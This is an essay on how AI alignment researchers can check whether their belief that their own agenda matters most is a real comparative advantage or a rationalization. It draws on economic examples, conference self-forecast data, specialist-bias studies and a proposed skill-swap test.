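# How alignment researchers can check whether their comparative advantage is real or a rationalization

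## What comparative advantage does and does not justify

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. Researchers divide among several agendas, each with its own view of the problem and set of methods. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. Others work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, or on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave. Nobody can work on all of these agendas, so each researcher has to choose.

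Researchers get little feedback on whether they chose the right work. Much of the danger that worries the field comes from systems nobody has built yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Success on today's models therefore doesn't show that a method will matter when the stakes are highest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that many tasks in alignment research are "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks now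 exist for particular failures such as deception.

Alignment researchers have little to correct them, so those who are good at one kind of work tend to conclude that it matters most. Some of them are doing the work they should be doing. For others, the conclusion mainly serves their comfort, career or pride. Both groups are likely to defend their choice as their comparative advantage, so this section examines how much that defense can justify.

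### Two researchers, two agendas

Comparative advantage is an idea from economics. The person who has it in some task is the one who gives up least of other valuable work by doing that task, which is a different thing from being the best at it. Take two researchers who could each spend a year on interpretability or on theory:

| Researcher | Interpretability (units a year) | Theory (units a year) | Theory given up per unit of interpretability |
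|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

A is better at both, but A gives up 0.8 units of theory for each unit of interpretability, while B gives up only a third of a unit. So B should do interpretability and A should do theory. Suppose the field needs just 2 units of theory. If B spends the full year supplying them, A can produce 10 units of interpretability. If A supplies them instead, that takes a quarter of the year, and A can produce 7.5 units of interpretability in the rest of it while B produces 6. The second arrangement yields the same theory and 13.5 units of interpretability instead of 10.

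The example assumes that people want both kinds of work. Suppose one unit of theory is worth *v* units of interpretability, and each extra unit is worth as much as the last. A does more good in theory when 8*v* exceeds 10, or *v* is above 1.25. B does more good in theory when 2*v* exceeds 6, or *v* is above 3. Between 1.25 and 3, the two should split up as described. Below 1.25 both should do interpretability, and above 3 both should do theory, even though B is bad at it. The table of outputs does not include *v*, which A and B have to estimate by thinking about AI rather than about themselves.

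*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, research notes from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point with an example. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. With unlimited room in both roles, both should do outreach. If there is room for only one person in each, Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would have more impact in outreach. Comparative advantage can therefore favour the role in which someone has less *personal fit*, meaning their productivity compared with that of the other people likely to do the job: Dave is half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach.

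A person's best choice also depends on what others will do. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, and outreach has room for only one person, Carlie should go into research and produce her 2 units, because a second outreach worker would add nothing. People seldom know enough to make this calculation, because they would need to know how good others are at each job those others could take. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to start with the role in which they would do the most good ignoring coordination, and to adjust only as they get evidence about others. In a simple case from its own history, Benjamin Todd and an acquaintance named Matt were each considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. Todd looked like the better manager and Matt the better earner, which made the ideal division fairly clear.

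Ben West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, describes job candidates who believed they were the world's best at optimising their employer's obscure database. They reasoned that because no charity needed this skill, they should stay where they were. They had considered how rare their skill was without accounting for demand. West recommends applying anyway and letting the hiring manager, who can see the other applicants, make the comparison. He finds that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

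### Three claims that travel together

A researcher who says "I should do interpretability because it's my comparative advantage" is usually making three claims. The first is the *importance claim*, that the agenda matters for making AI safe, which is true or false regardless of who says it. The second is that one more researcher would add more to this agenda than to others. The third is the *fit claim*, that this person should work on it because of their skills and alternatives.

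An important agenda may already have all the people it can use. The Effective Altruism Forum post *comparative advantage in the talent market* gives an example from animal welfare. Of two activists, the more experienced one also has a biology degree, and so should normally research meat replacements and leave advocacy to the other. But if the world had plenty of capable meat researchers and too few activists, the biologist should go into advocacy too. The biologist's best choice changes with the scarcity of other people's abilities, even though the two activists' own abilities stay the same.

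A researcher's skills bear only on the fit claim, not on whether the agenda is important. Specialists may know their agenda better than outsiders do, and that knowledge should count in judging its importance. For example, an interpretability researcher who has watched a method fail on larger models has evidence about importance, and can explain it to someone who has never trained a model. But being quick at the work isn't evidence of importance, because the researcher would be just as quick if the agenda were a dead end.

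*Rationalization* here means adopting the importance claim because of the fit claim. For example, a researcher notices that interpretability suits them, comes to believe that it is what AI safety most needs, and finds the reasons afterwards. This is one product of motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true shapes what they conclude. A rationalized importance claim can still be correct, but the researcher would have believed it even if it were false.

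People can also make the opposite mistake, using "I am the wrong person for this" as an excuse to avoid important work. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) describes this among effective altruists. Many of them agreed that technical safety research was the most important problem and had the quantitative skills for it, but had never seriously tried it. They saw many researchers around them who seemed far smarter, and concluded that their own advantage must lie in policy or philosophy. tlevin suspects that status and self-esteem explain much of this, since people like spending time on what they already do better than those around them. This is one observer's impression, not a survey finding, but the mechanism would produce both mistakes equally well.

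### Fit first or importance first

Published advice differs on how much weight fit should get. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), alignment researcher Richard Ngo tells newcomers to choose among the ways of working on AI safety "based primarily on your personal fit", meaning a combination of what they are really good at and what they really enjoy. He argues that the gap between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs other differences in impact between most pairs of safety jobs. He suggests finding one's fit through hands-on projects with fast feedback. He says one sign of a good fit is frustration that everyone else seems to be missing the point, though some top researchers told him they had never felt this.

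tlevin starts from the other end. List the options by how much good they would do if one turned out to be very good at them, try the top one, and move down only on good evidence of a poor fit. The argument is arithmetical: if technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, then adding 0.01% to the world's stock of it beats adding 0.1% to the stock of policy work. "I'm a people person" does not qualify as good evidence. Having worked on a long project with weak feedback, and having hated it for that reason, comes closer. tlevin counts a past decision of their own among the failures: being interested in policy, a good writer and talker and a US citizen was not enough to justify skipping the trial.

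Eleven months later, in a May 2023 edit, tlevin withdrew the conclusion and recommended that most people early in their careers go into AI governance, except those with exceptional research talent or a very strong fit elsewhere. tlevin writes that the reasoning still holds, but that governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. This exposes the weak point of the rule. Someone who starts from importance depends on how they rank problems that year, and may spend the year retraining for work they later rank lower.

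The disagreement is narrower than it looks. If impact is roughly the importance of the work multiplied by the person's fit, then each rule assumes that a different factor varies more. A person who is five times as productive in one job should take it over a job that is three times as important, but should choose the more important job if those numbers are swapped. Neither author offers measurements. Ngo is also comparing kinds of job, such as research, engineering, operations and politics, and he does not treat the choice of research agenda as a matter of taste. In the same post he names scalable oversight, interpretability and alignment theory as the most promising areas of research, and lists several lines of work that he thinks newcomers overrate. The sensible reading is that researchers should use fit to choose among agendas that have already passed some test of importance, because an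 agenda that contributes nothing has no impact, however well it suits the researcher.

Neither rule prevents rationalization. A researcher following Ngo can declare all the agendas about equally important and so choose by fit alone. One following tlevin can inflate the importance of a favourite agenda, or treat a weak excuse as good evidence of poor fit. Both rules require researchers to judge importance without considering their own qualifications.

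### When the other worker is an AI agent

Comparative advantage depends on who else can do the work, and that now includes AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

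Those tasks span AI research in general. For alignment specifically, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents propose training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and test those methods on public benchmarks. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the humans' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The experiment covers only failures that a benchmark can score, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them.

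Agents have changed the supply of some kinds of alignment work much more than others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments, conceptual research, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, and considers experiments the most obvious match for current agents. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, would give agents the tasks with a checkable score and have people keep deciding which scores are worth raising. David Demitri Africa concludes that the field should basically stop hiring people mainly to run experiments that someone else has specified.

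If agents can easily produce interpretability results, an extra unit of interpretability loses value and *v* rises. Once *v* passes 3, Researcher B from the example should move to theory, even though B's skills haven't changed. But if B is good at directing agents, and they raise B's interpretability output from 6 units to 24 while leaving theory at 2, the switching point rises from 3 to 12, which favours staying in interpretability. B also can't count on keeping an advantage over agents in theory. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Because agents can change both *v* and a researcher's output, researchers need to recheck claims about fit that were sound in 2024.

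### Reading the result of a check

Several procedures might help a researcher tell a sound belief that an agenda is important from a rationalized one. In the skill-swap test, for instance, researchers ask themselves whether they would recommend the agenda to someone with different skills. Like a medical test, any such check can be wrong in two ways. It can give a *false pass* to a rationalized belief or raise a *false alarm* about a sound one, meaning one the researcher holds for reasons that bear on the agenda.

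Suppose that 100 of 200 importance claims are rationalizations and 100 are sound, and that a check flags 60% of the rationalizations and 20% of the sound claims. It flags 60 rationalizations and 20 sound claims, so a flagged claim has a 60 in 80 chance of being a rationalization, or 75%. It passes 40 rationalizations and 80 sound claims, so a claim that passes still has a 40 in 120 chance of being a rationalization, or 33%. A researcher who started at even odds learns something from either result, but not enough to be certain.

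The starting probability of rationalizing matters as much as the check. If a researcher starts with only a 20% chance of rationalizing, a flag from the same check raises it to 43%, so their belief in their comparative advantage is still more likely sound than not. Evidence that researchers overrate their own work is a reason to start with a higher probability.

The check's error rates depend on who runs it. Researchers usually examine themselves, and a person who can talk themselves into an agenda can often explain away a question about it. Suppose that this halves the share of rationalizations the check catches, from 60% to 30%, while false alarms stay at 20%. If the starting odds are even, a pass then lowers the probability of rationalization only from 50% to 47%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing but may well feel reassured. This is a good reason to prefer checks whose outcome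 someone else decides, or whose terms the researcher fixed before knowing the answer.

All these probabilities concern how the researcher came to hold the belief, not whether the agenda matters. A flag is a reason for the researcher to argue for the agenda's importance again from the beginning, without appealing to their own talents. In some cases the argument will hold up, and the researcher can then go back to working on the agenda.

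## How accurately researchers judge their own work

Before running any check, a researcher needs a starting estimate of how likely they are to be rationalizing. The best data on how researchers judge their own work come from machine-learning conferences, where thousands of authors predicted how their papers would fare before learning the results. These studies covered papers, not alignment agendas, so they can show whether researchers tend to overrate their work but not how often that tendency leads to false claims about its importance.

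### Forecasts about one's own papers

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked every author how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) analyses the 9,907 answers. The organisers sent the survey four days after the submission deadline, before anyone had seen a review, and reminded authors in the question that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years. The median answer was still 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

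In more than 5% of their predictions, authors gave their paper a 100% chance of acceptance. Predictions up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, predictions were uncorrelated with outcomes, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author gave it 50%.

Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower is better. The senior researchers whom NeurIPS invited to oversee its reviewers averaged 0.33, and the people it invited to review averaged 0.36. Both groups would have done better by giving every one of their own papers a 50% chance (a score of 0.25) or a 25% chance (about 0.19).

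Random reviewing can't explain these high predictions. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. But the more random the decisions are, the closer every prediction should be to the usual acceptance rate, and most authors predicted far above it. The survey's weaknesses are a better objection. Authors responded for only 27% of the possible author-paper pairs, although the papers they responded about were accepted at almost the normal rate. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case reviewers or co-authors saw their answers, despite a promise of privacy, but they would have had to exaggerate a great deal to raise the figure from 26% to 70%.

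Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed with each other about as often, 32% of the time, so the disagreement between authors and reviewers may not come only from authors knowing their papers better. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that an objective ranking of papers may be hard or impossible to reach, even for the people who wrote them.

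### Rankings among one's own papers

Authors' rankings of their own papers agreed with the conference two thirds of the time. Rastogi and colleagues got very similar results when they ordered each author's papers by the acceptance chances the author had predicted. So these predictions helped to compare papers by the same author, though they were mostly useless for comparing papers by different authors.

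The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran its own test of such rankings in 2023. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own papers, covering 2,592 submissions. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave an average of 4.80 to the papers that authors ranked first and 4.50 to those they ranked last. The conference accepted about 38% of the first-ranked papers and 26% of the last-ranked ones. Authors also predicted fairly well how often reviewers' scores would fail to match their rankings. On average, they gave a 36.6% chance that their last-ranked paper would score at least as high as their first-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2% of them.

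The ICML team then used the rankings to correct the review scores. Their procedure, the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the scores of an author's papers as little as possible to make their order match the author's ranking. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third is better than the second. The mechanism replaces both the 7 and the 4 with 5.5 and leaves the others alone. To test it, the team drew one review score per paper, corrected it, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. For authors with two submissions, the correction cut the mean squared error from 2.55 to 2.17, Su, Zhang and colleagues report in *Rejoinder* (2026), their reply to published comments. Part of that gain may come from averaging scores across papers, which would reduce some noise even if the author's ranking were worthless.

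Reviewers' scores are a doubtful standard, so Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) compared the same rankings with 16 months of citations in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*. First-ranked papers averaged 20 citations, twice as many as last-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, while 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do.

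The averages make this result look stronger than it is. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked first averaged 13.5 more citations than those they ranked last, but the medians were 8 and 6, so a few highly cited papers account for most of the gap. One paper with 979 citations has a large effect because its authors ranked it first while reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper alone adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group it falls in. Without it, the gap between first-ranked and last-ranked papers would shrink to about 10 citations, and the gap between those that reviewers finally scored highest and lowest would grow from 8 to about 11, so the authors' lead over the reviewers among accepted papers depends on this one paper. The authors' lead is more robust among rejected papers, where first-ranked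 papers averaged 12.4 citations and last-ranked ones 6.4, while the groups based on reviewers' scores barely differed, at 10.0 and 9.2.

Nothing depended on these rankings, and only 59.4% of the 2023 authors said they would be likely to give the same ones if ICML used them to make decisions. Commentators on the experiment expected some authors to favour a graduating student's paper, or to rank a borderline paper above a safe one. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), one of the comments, points out that authors could try different strategies from year to year. ICML's 2026 policy keeps the stakes fairly low. Ranking is optional, and a large disagreement between the ranking and the reviews only alerts the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, who can reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer (Su and Su, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*). The alert doesn't show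 whether the authors judged the paper better or worse than the reviewers did. In May 2026 the ICML team was running a randomized test of the policy and expected results later that year.

Asking researchers to name only their best paper may be harder to game. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that an author who may nominate only one paper for an award does best by naming the one they think is best, if they simply want the nominated paper to score well.

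### Why comparisons with other people's work go wrong

*Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen, 2016) asked 1,819 researchers from three American universities to compare pairs of papers and choose the one that had influenced their own work more. When one paper was their own and the other was among the most cited papers in their reference lists, they chose their own 61% of the time, although it had more citations in only 0.5% of these pairs. When both papers were their own, they chose the more cited one 61% of the time, and almost 75% of the time when the two differed by 50 citations or more.

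The question was about influence on the researcher's own work, and people do build on what they did before, so the first result may reflect that rather than vanity. Radicchi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that when neither paper was the researcher's own, researchers chose the more cited one only 51% of the time. So citations may be a poor measure of what influences a scientist, except when the scientist wrote both papers.

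Together with the conference data, the study still supports the practical rule that comparisons among one's own options deserve more trust than comparisons of one's own work with other people's. To see why, suppose an author's rating of one of their papers is *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the paper's quality, *b* is the amount by which the author overrates everything they write, and *e* is random error. When the author compares two of their own papers, *b* cancels because it is in both ratings, but it biases the result when they compare their paper with a stranger's.

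An interpretability researcher is therefore in a fairly good position to choose between two interpretability projects, but in a worse position to judge whether interpretability matters more than agent foundations, which is what an importance claim requires. Having worked on both agendas helps less than one might expect, because the inflation cancels only if it is equal on both sides, and people are likely to rate the agenda they are better at more generously.

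### Specialists who recommend their own specialty

Doctors recommending a treatment face a choice closer to the one between agendas. Localized prostate cancer is a well-studied case because surgery and radiotherapy are both common treatments and different specialists deliver them. In *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists*, Fowler and colleagues (2000) surveyed 504 urologists, who perform the surgery, and 559 radiation oncologists, who give the radiotherapy. Most of each group recommended the treatment they deliver, according to Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists for Treatment*.

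Specialists also tend to favor their own treatment when advising real patients. *Two specialists two recommendations* (2023) followed 108 men who each consulted a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Urologists recommended surgery 79% of the time, radiation oncologists recommended radiation 68% of the time, and the two doctors agreed about only 33 of the men. When they disagreed, urologists more often recommended surgery, while radiation oncologists tended to call the two treatments equally appropriate.

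The specialists also disagree about facts. *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, a national survey of American specialists, found that each group believed its own treatment gave better survival, so at least one group was wrong. These beliefs are comparable to importance claims, because survival doesn't depend on which doctor is asking.

Better evidence narrows such gaps but does not close them. *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy* asked both groups when to irradiate patients after surgery. Radiation oncologists were on average 27 percentage points more likely to recommend radiation, even though a randomized trial had covered such patients. The groups did agree about several of the higher-risk cases. Kishan, Duchesne and colleagues, in *Specialty biases influence recommended treatment strategies*, found that specialists favoured treatments they could deliver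 themselves in nearly every scenario, whether or not high-level evidence supported those treatments.

Specialists do sometimes agree. In *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low-risk prostate cancer*, 96% of urologists and 89% of radiation oncologists said active surveillance (monitoring the cancer instead of treating it at once) was effective. But nearly all of both groups offered surveillance themselves, so neither had to endorse a rival's treatment. *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?* provides a better counterexample. It found that British urologists preferred radiotherapy to radical surgery, their own specialty's treatment, for localized prostate cancer. Local custom can evidently outweigh a specialist's training.

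This evidence applies only partly to research agendas. Few urologists can have chosen their specialty because of their views on prostate surgery, so those views probably came from the job. But many alignment researchers chose an agenda because they already thought it important. If a survey found that interpretability researchers rated interpretability highest, that choice could explain the whole result without any bias. However, the doctors still favoured their own treatments despite having survival data and randomized trials to correct them. Alignment researchers have no comparable evidence about the future systems that worry them most, so any bias they start with is more likely to persist.

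### Why looking inward doesn't settle it

The main obstacle to judging one's own work by honest self-examination is what the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues named the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. According to research summarized in Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, people deny that wishful thinking affects them even when experimenters can show that it does, and those who admit to past biases still deny that their current beliefs are biased. On the standard account, people correct the biases they detect, so the biases that remain are those they failed to notice. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found blind spots at least as large in people who did better on tests of thinking as in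 those who did worse.

Cusimano and Lombrozo's own experiments found an exception. Adults recruited online held some beliefs they considered morally good, on questions such as the existence of God and free will, while admitting that they lacked evidence for them. In further experiments, when the researchers induced participants to reason in a morally motivated way, the participants recognized that moral considerations had swayed them, approved of it, and did not show the usual blind spot.

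If the same holds for researchers, self-examination can fail in two ways. Someone who believes in an agenda because it suits their career probably won't notice that motive. Someone who believes in it out of loyalty to their team, or because giving up on a neglected approach feels irresponsible, may notice the motive but see nothing wrong with it. A researcher who finds nothing to correct through self-examination has therefore learned little about whether the agenda is important.

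### What self-correction can achieve

Resolving to judge evidence fairly does little good. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting findings on whether it deters murder. People judged the study that agreed with them to be better, even when told to be objective and unbiased. They were less biased when asked, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. An interpretability researcher with a promising experiment can similarly ask whether the sample would have seemed large enough if the method had failed.

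Training can also help. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single session with either an instructional video or a computer game that let them practise and gave them feedback on their mistakes. The games reduced biases, including confirmation bias and the blind spot itself, by about 30% or more immediately afterwards, and most of the effect lasted at least two months. The videos worked less well. These results were scores on tests of bias, so in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) looked for an effect on a realistic decision. Graduate students worked through a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was connected to the training. Those who happened to be scheduled for training before the case were less likely to choose the inferior solution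 that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

That case had a better and a worse answer, and the students' careers didn't depend on which they chose. A researcher judging their own agenda has no known answer to check against and a good deal to lose. This kind of training is worth an afternoon, but it doesn't make someone a reliable judge of whether their own work is as important as they claim.

Motivated reasoning may also be weaker than its reputation suggests. *The Fairest Test* was written by a political scientist who trained among the leading theorists of motivated reasoning. That researcher's studies of Covid-19 misinformation with Ethan Porter and Tom Wood repeatedly found that beliefs moved toward the evidence, even among sceptics. The participants may not have cared enough about the topics, so a follow-up study with Patrick Liu asked people what mattered to them and used a language model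 to write counterarguments aimed at those concerns. Calm counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, while vitriolic ones hardened their views.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), concludes more cautiously that information can shift motivated beliefs, especially when scientists clearly agree, but that the shift is often small and people resist more when a belief is central to their identity. Alignment researchers have no clear consensus on agendas to defer to, and someone who introduces themselves as "an interpretability researcher" has tied the agenda to their identity. A good objection will probably still affect how important they think the agenda is, and is more likely to if it comes from a colleague who isn't attacking them.

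## Asking whether you would recommend the agenda to someone with different skills

Researchers who can't find a bias through introspection can still check their recommendations for inconsistencies. In the skill-swap test, which they can do alone on paper, they ask whether they would recommend their agenda to someone who is equally able but has different skills.

### Running the test

Take Ruth, an invented interpretability researcher who believes interpretability is what AI safety most needs. She starts by listing her reasons, leaving out any about herself. Her list can include "We can't tell whether a model is deceiving us without looking inside it" but not "I get results quickly". She writes it before asking whether she would recommend interpretability to someone with different skills, so that she can't adjust the list to suit her answer.

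Ruth then describes Jonas, a physicist who would be about equally good at interpretability and agent foundations. He can be real or invented, but he has to be as talented as she is. If he were weaker, she might steer him away from any difficult agenda, and her advice wouldn't show how important she thinks her own agenda is.

Next, Ruth writes down which agenda Jonas should choose and why, then compares those reasons with her list. An agenda is equally important whether she or Jonas works on it, so swapping the skills should change only the fit claim. If interpretability seems less important to her when she thinks about Jonas, her own skill was probably making it look important.

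### What the advice implies

Suppose the value of someone's work is the agenda's importance multiplied by their fit. Fit compares a person with a typical researcher on the agenda, so importance here means what one more typical researcher would contribute. Ruth scores interpretability 6 for importance and agent foundations 10.

| Researcher | Fit: interpretability | Fit: agent foundations | Value: interpretability | Value: agent foundations |
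|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Jonas | 3 | 3 | 18 | 30 |

Ruth should stay in interpretability and Jonas should choose agent foundations. Ruth can consistently believe both, because she is staying for her fit with the work and has already scored agent foundations as more important. But if she recommends interpretability to Jonas, who fits both agendas equally well, she implies that its importance is above 10. Either she doesn't believe the 6 she wrote down, or she has a reason that isn't on her list.

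More generally, recommending one agenda over another to someone implies that

importance of the recommended agenda ÷ importance of the other > fit for the other ÷ fit for the recommended one.

For Ruth herself, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. With agent foundations at 10, she should stay in interpretability if its importance is anything above 4. Her career choice is therefore very weak evidence of how important her agenda is. A rationalized importance claim may also mislead the people she advises without harming her. If she inflates interpretability's importance from 6 to 11, her own choice doesn't change, but each researcher like Jonas whom she persuades to join her produces 18 units of value instead of 30.

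Ruth can get a more exact figure by varying the skills of the person she advises. She keeps their fit for agent foundations at 3 and asks how high their fit for interpretability must be before she would recommend it. By her own scores, the answer should be 5. If she would recommend it to someone with a fit of 4, she is treating interpretability's importance as at least 7.5, or at least 15 if a fit of 2 is enough.

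### Reading the answer

A researcher with a real comparative advantage would answer, "No, they lack the skills." Ruth might say this of Lena, a mathematician whose fit is 1 for interpretability and 5 for agent foundations. But Lena's skills alone explain this answer, so it doesn't test how important Ruth thinks each agenda is. Ruth should ask the same question about someone like Jonas, who could work on either.

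The answer "No, other work matters more" contradicts a list that puts interpretability first. It shows that Ruth based her claim about interpretability's importance on her own fit for the work. She should withdraw that claim and change what she tells newcomers and funders, but she needn't change jobs, since at 6 and 10 she is still more useful where she is.

This answer probably deserves more weight than a pass, because researchers have no reason to admit this unless they believe it. Suppose 30% of researchers whose claim of importance is a rationalization would admit it, and 5% of those whose claim is sound. Starting from even odds, the admission raises the probability of rationalization to 86%, while its absence lowers the probability only to 42%. These rates are invented, but the admission will shift the probability much more than its absence does whenever few people make it and most of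 those who do have been rationalizing.

Researchers who wrongly pass this test mostly do so by answering "Yes, everyone should." That answer can be correct. If interpretability's importance were really 20, Jonas would produce 60 units there and 30 in agent foundations. But Ruth may instead have talked herself into an importance of 12. She would then expect Jonas to produce 36 units in interpretability and 30 in agent foundations, so she would recommend interpretability to him and see nothing inconsistent in her advice. The test can catch researchers who use one importance score for themselves and another for everyone else, but not those who have fully convinced themselves of an inflated score.

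Ruth can test a "yes" further by considering Lena again. Recommending interpretability to Lena implies that it is more than five times as important as agent foundations. If Ruth hesitates, she has learned that her enthusiasm for interpretability has limits. Otherwise, she has a specific claim to defend, which is easier to argue about than "interpretability matters most".

Ruth might also say that interpretability already has enough people. This is a legitimate reason, but it concerns the value of one more researcher, not the importance of the agenda. She can exclude it by asking whether Jonas should replace her if she left, since the number of researchers would then stay the same.

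The same test applies to published career advice. In 2022, tlevin urged people to try technical safety research despite having chosen policy, so tlevin's own skills probably weren't driving the advice. The 2023 edit favoured AI governance, which was closer to tlevin's own interests. Governance may well have become the better choice, but readers have to rely more on the edit's arguments because tlevin no longer gains credibility from recommending someone else's specialty.

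### Waking up with other skills

In the reverse form of the test, Ruth imagines waking up with Jonas's skills and none of her own. She keeps her knowledge of the field but loses her reputation in interpretability, her half-finished projects and her speed at the work. She then asks whether she would try to get back into interpretability or feel free to do something else. This version is useful for people who give others careful, conventional advice that they would never follow themselves. It is also harder, because Ruth has to imagine losing things she values.

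Julia Galef, who wrote a book about motivated reasoning, recommends several related thought experiments. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) lists six. One is the double-standard test, in which people ask whether they are judging others by a standard they wouldn't apply to themselves. Ruth could ask whether she would accept her argument if an agent foundations researcher used it to defend agent foundations. If "we don't yet know how it will help, but understanding is always useful" sounds weak there, it is an equally weak defense of her own agenda.

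Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* describes the outsider test, in which people ask whether they would decide differently without their current background in the matter. This is similar to the reverse skill swap, but people set aside their history as well as their skills. Someone who has spent four years on an agenda has a reason to defend it even if they were never much good at it, and the skill-swap test may miss that reason.

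Galef's other tests cover motives unrelated to skill. In the conformity test, people ask themselves whether they would keep an opinion if those around them, or someone they admire, didn't share it. A researcher whose teammates all believe in the agenda could honestly pass the skill-swap test and still fail this one. In the status quo test, people ask themselves whether they would choose their present situation if they weren't already in it.

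These tests are popular advice, but their popularity isn't evidence that they work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Galef found that telling people to avoid confirmation bias doesn't work, even with good explanations and many examples, and researchers are still studying what does. The skill-swap test at least gives people something specific to do, as the "consider the opposite" instruction does.

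### Do people reason better about others?

The skill-swap test assumes that people think more clearly about someone else's choice than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014) tested a similar idea in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named after the biblical king who advised others wisely but managed his own life badly. They asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had cheated, and to reason about what would happen next. They scored this reasoning as wiser when the students recognized the limits of their knowledge, considered other people's perspectives, looked for compromise and saw several ways the situation might develop. Students thinking about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher than those thinking about themselves.

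A second experiment, with 120 students, also varied the words they used while thinking. Some used "I" and "me", and others used names and third-person pronouns. On a scale where the average is zero, students who thought about their own relationship in the first person averaged −0.58. Those who thought about it in the third person averaged 0.15, close to the 0.20 and 0.35 of the two groups who thought about a friend. Frank and MacDonald (2018) rechecked this analysis and reproduced the published figures with the original team's code, but got different results for some of them in other software. In a third experiment, 469 adults imagined a betrayal involving friends or relatives. The pattern was similar but weaker, and people aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about their own problems than people aged 20 to 40.

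This suggests an easy variation on the test, in which Ruth writes a page on "Should Ruth work on interpretability?" as though she were someone else. But these experiments measured how people reasoned, not whether they reached the right conclusion. Part of the score came from how much people felt they needed more information. People know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so some of what looks like wisdom about friends may just be an accurate sense of that difference.

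Later studies found smaller effects. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six articles and found an average advantage of 0.32 standard deviations for reasoning about others. At that size, a random person thinking about someone else's conflict would outscore a random person thinking about their own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The advantage was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones, a pattern that often appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Lin and colleagues had too few articles to test whether that had happened here. Among working adults, who resemble alignment researchers more than students do, the advantage was 0.21.

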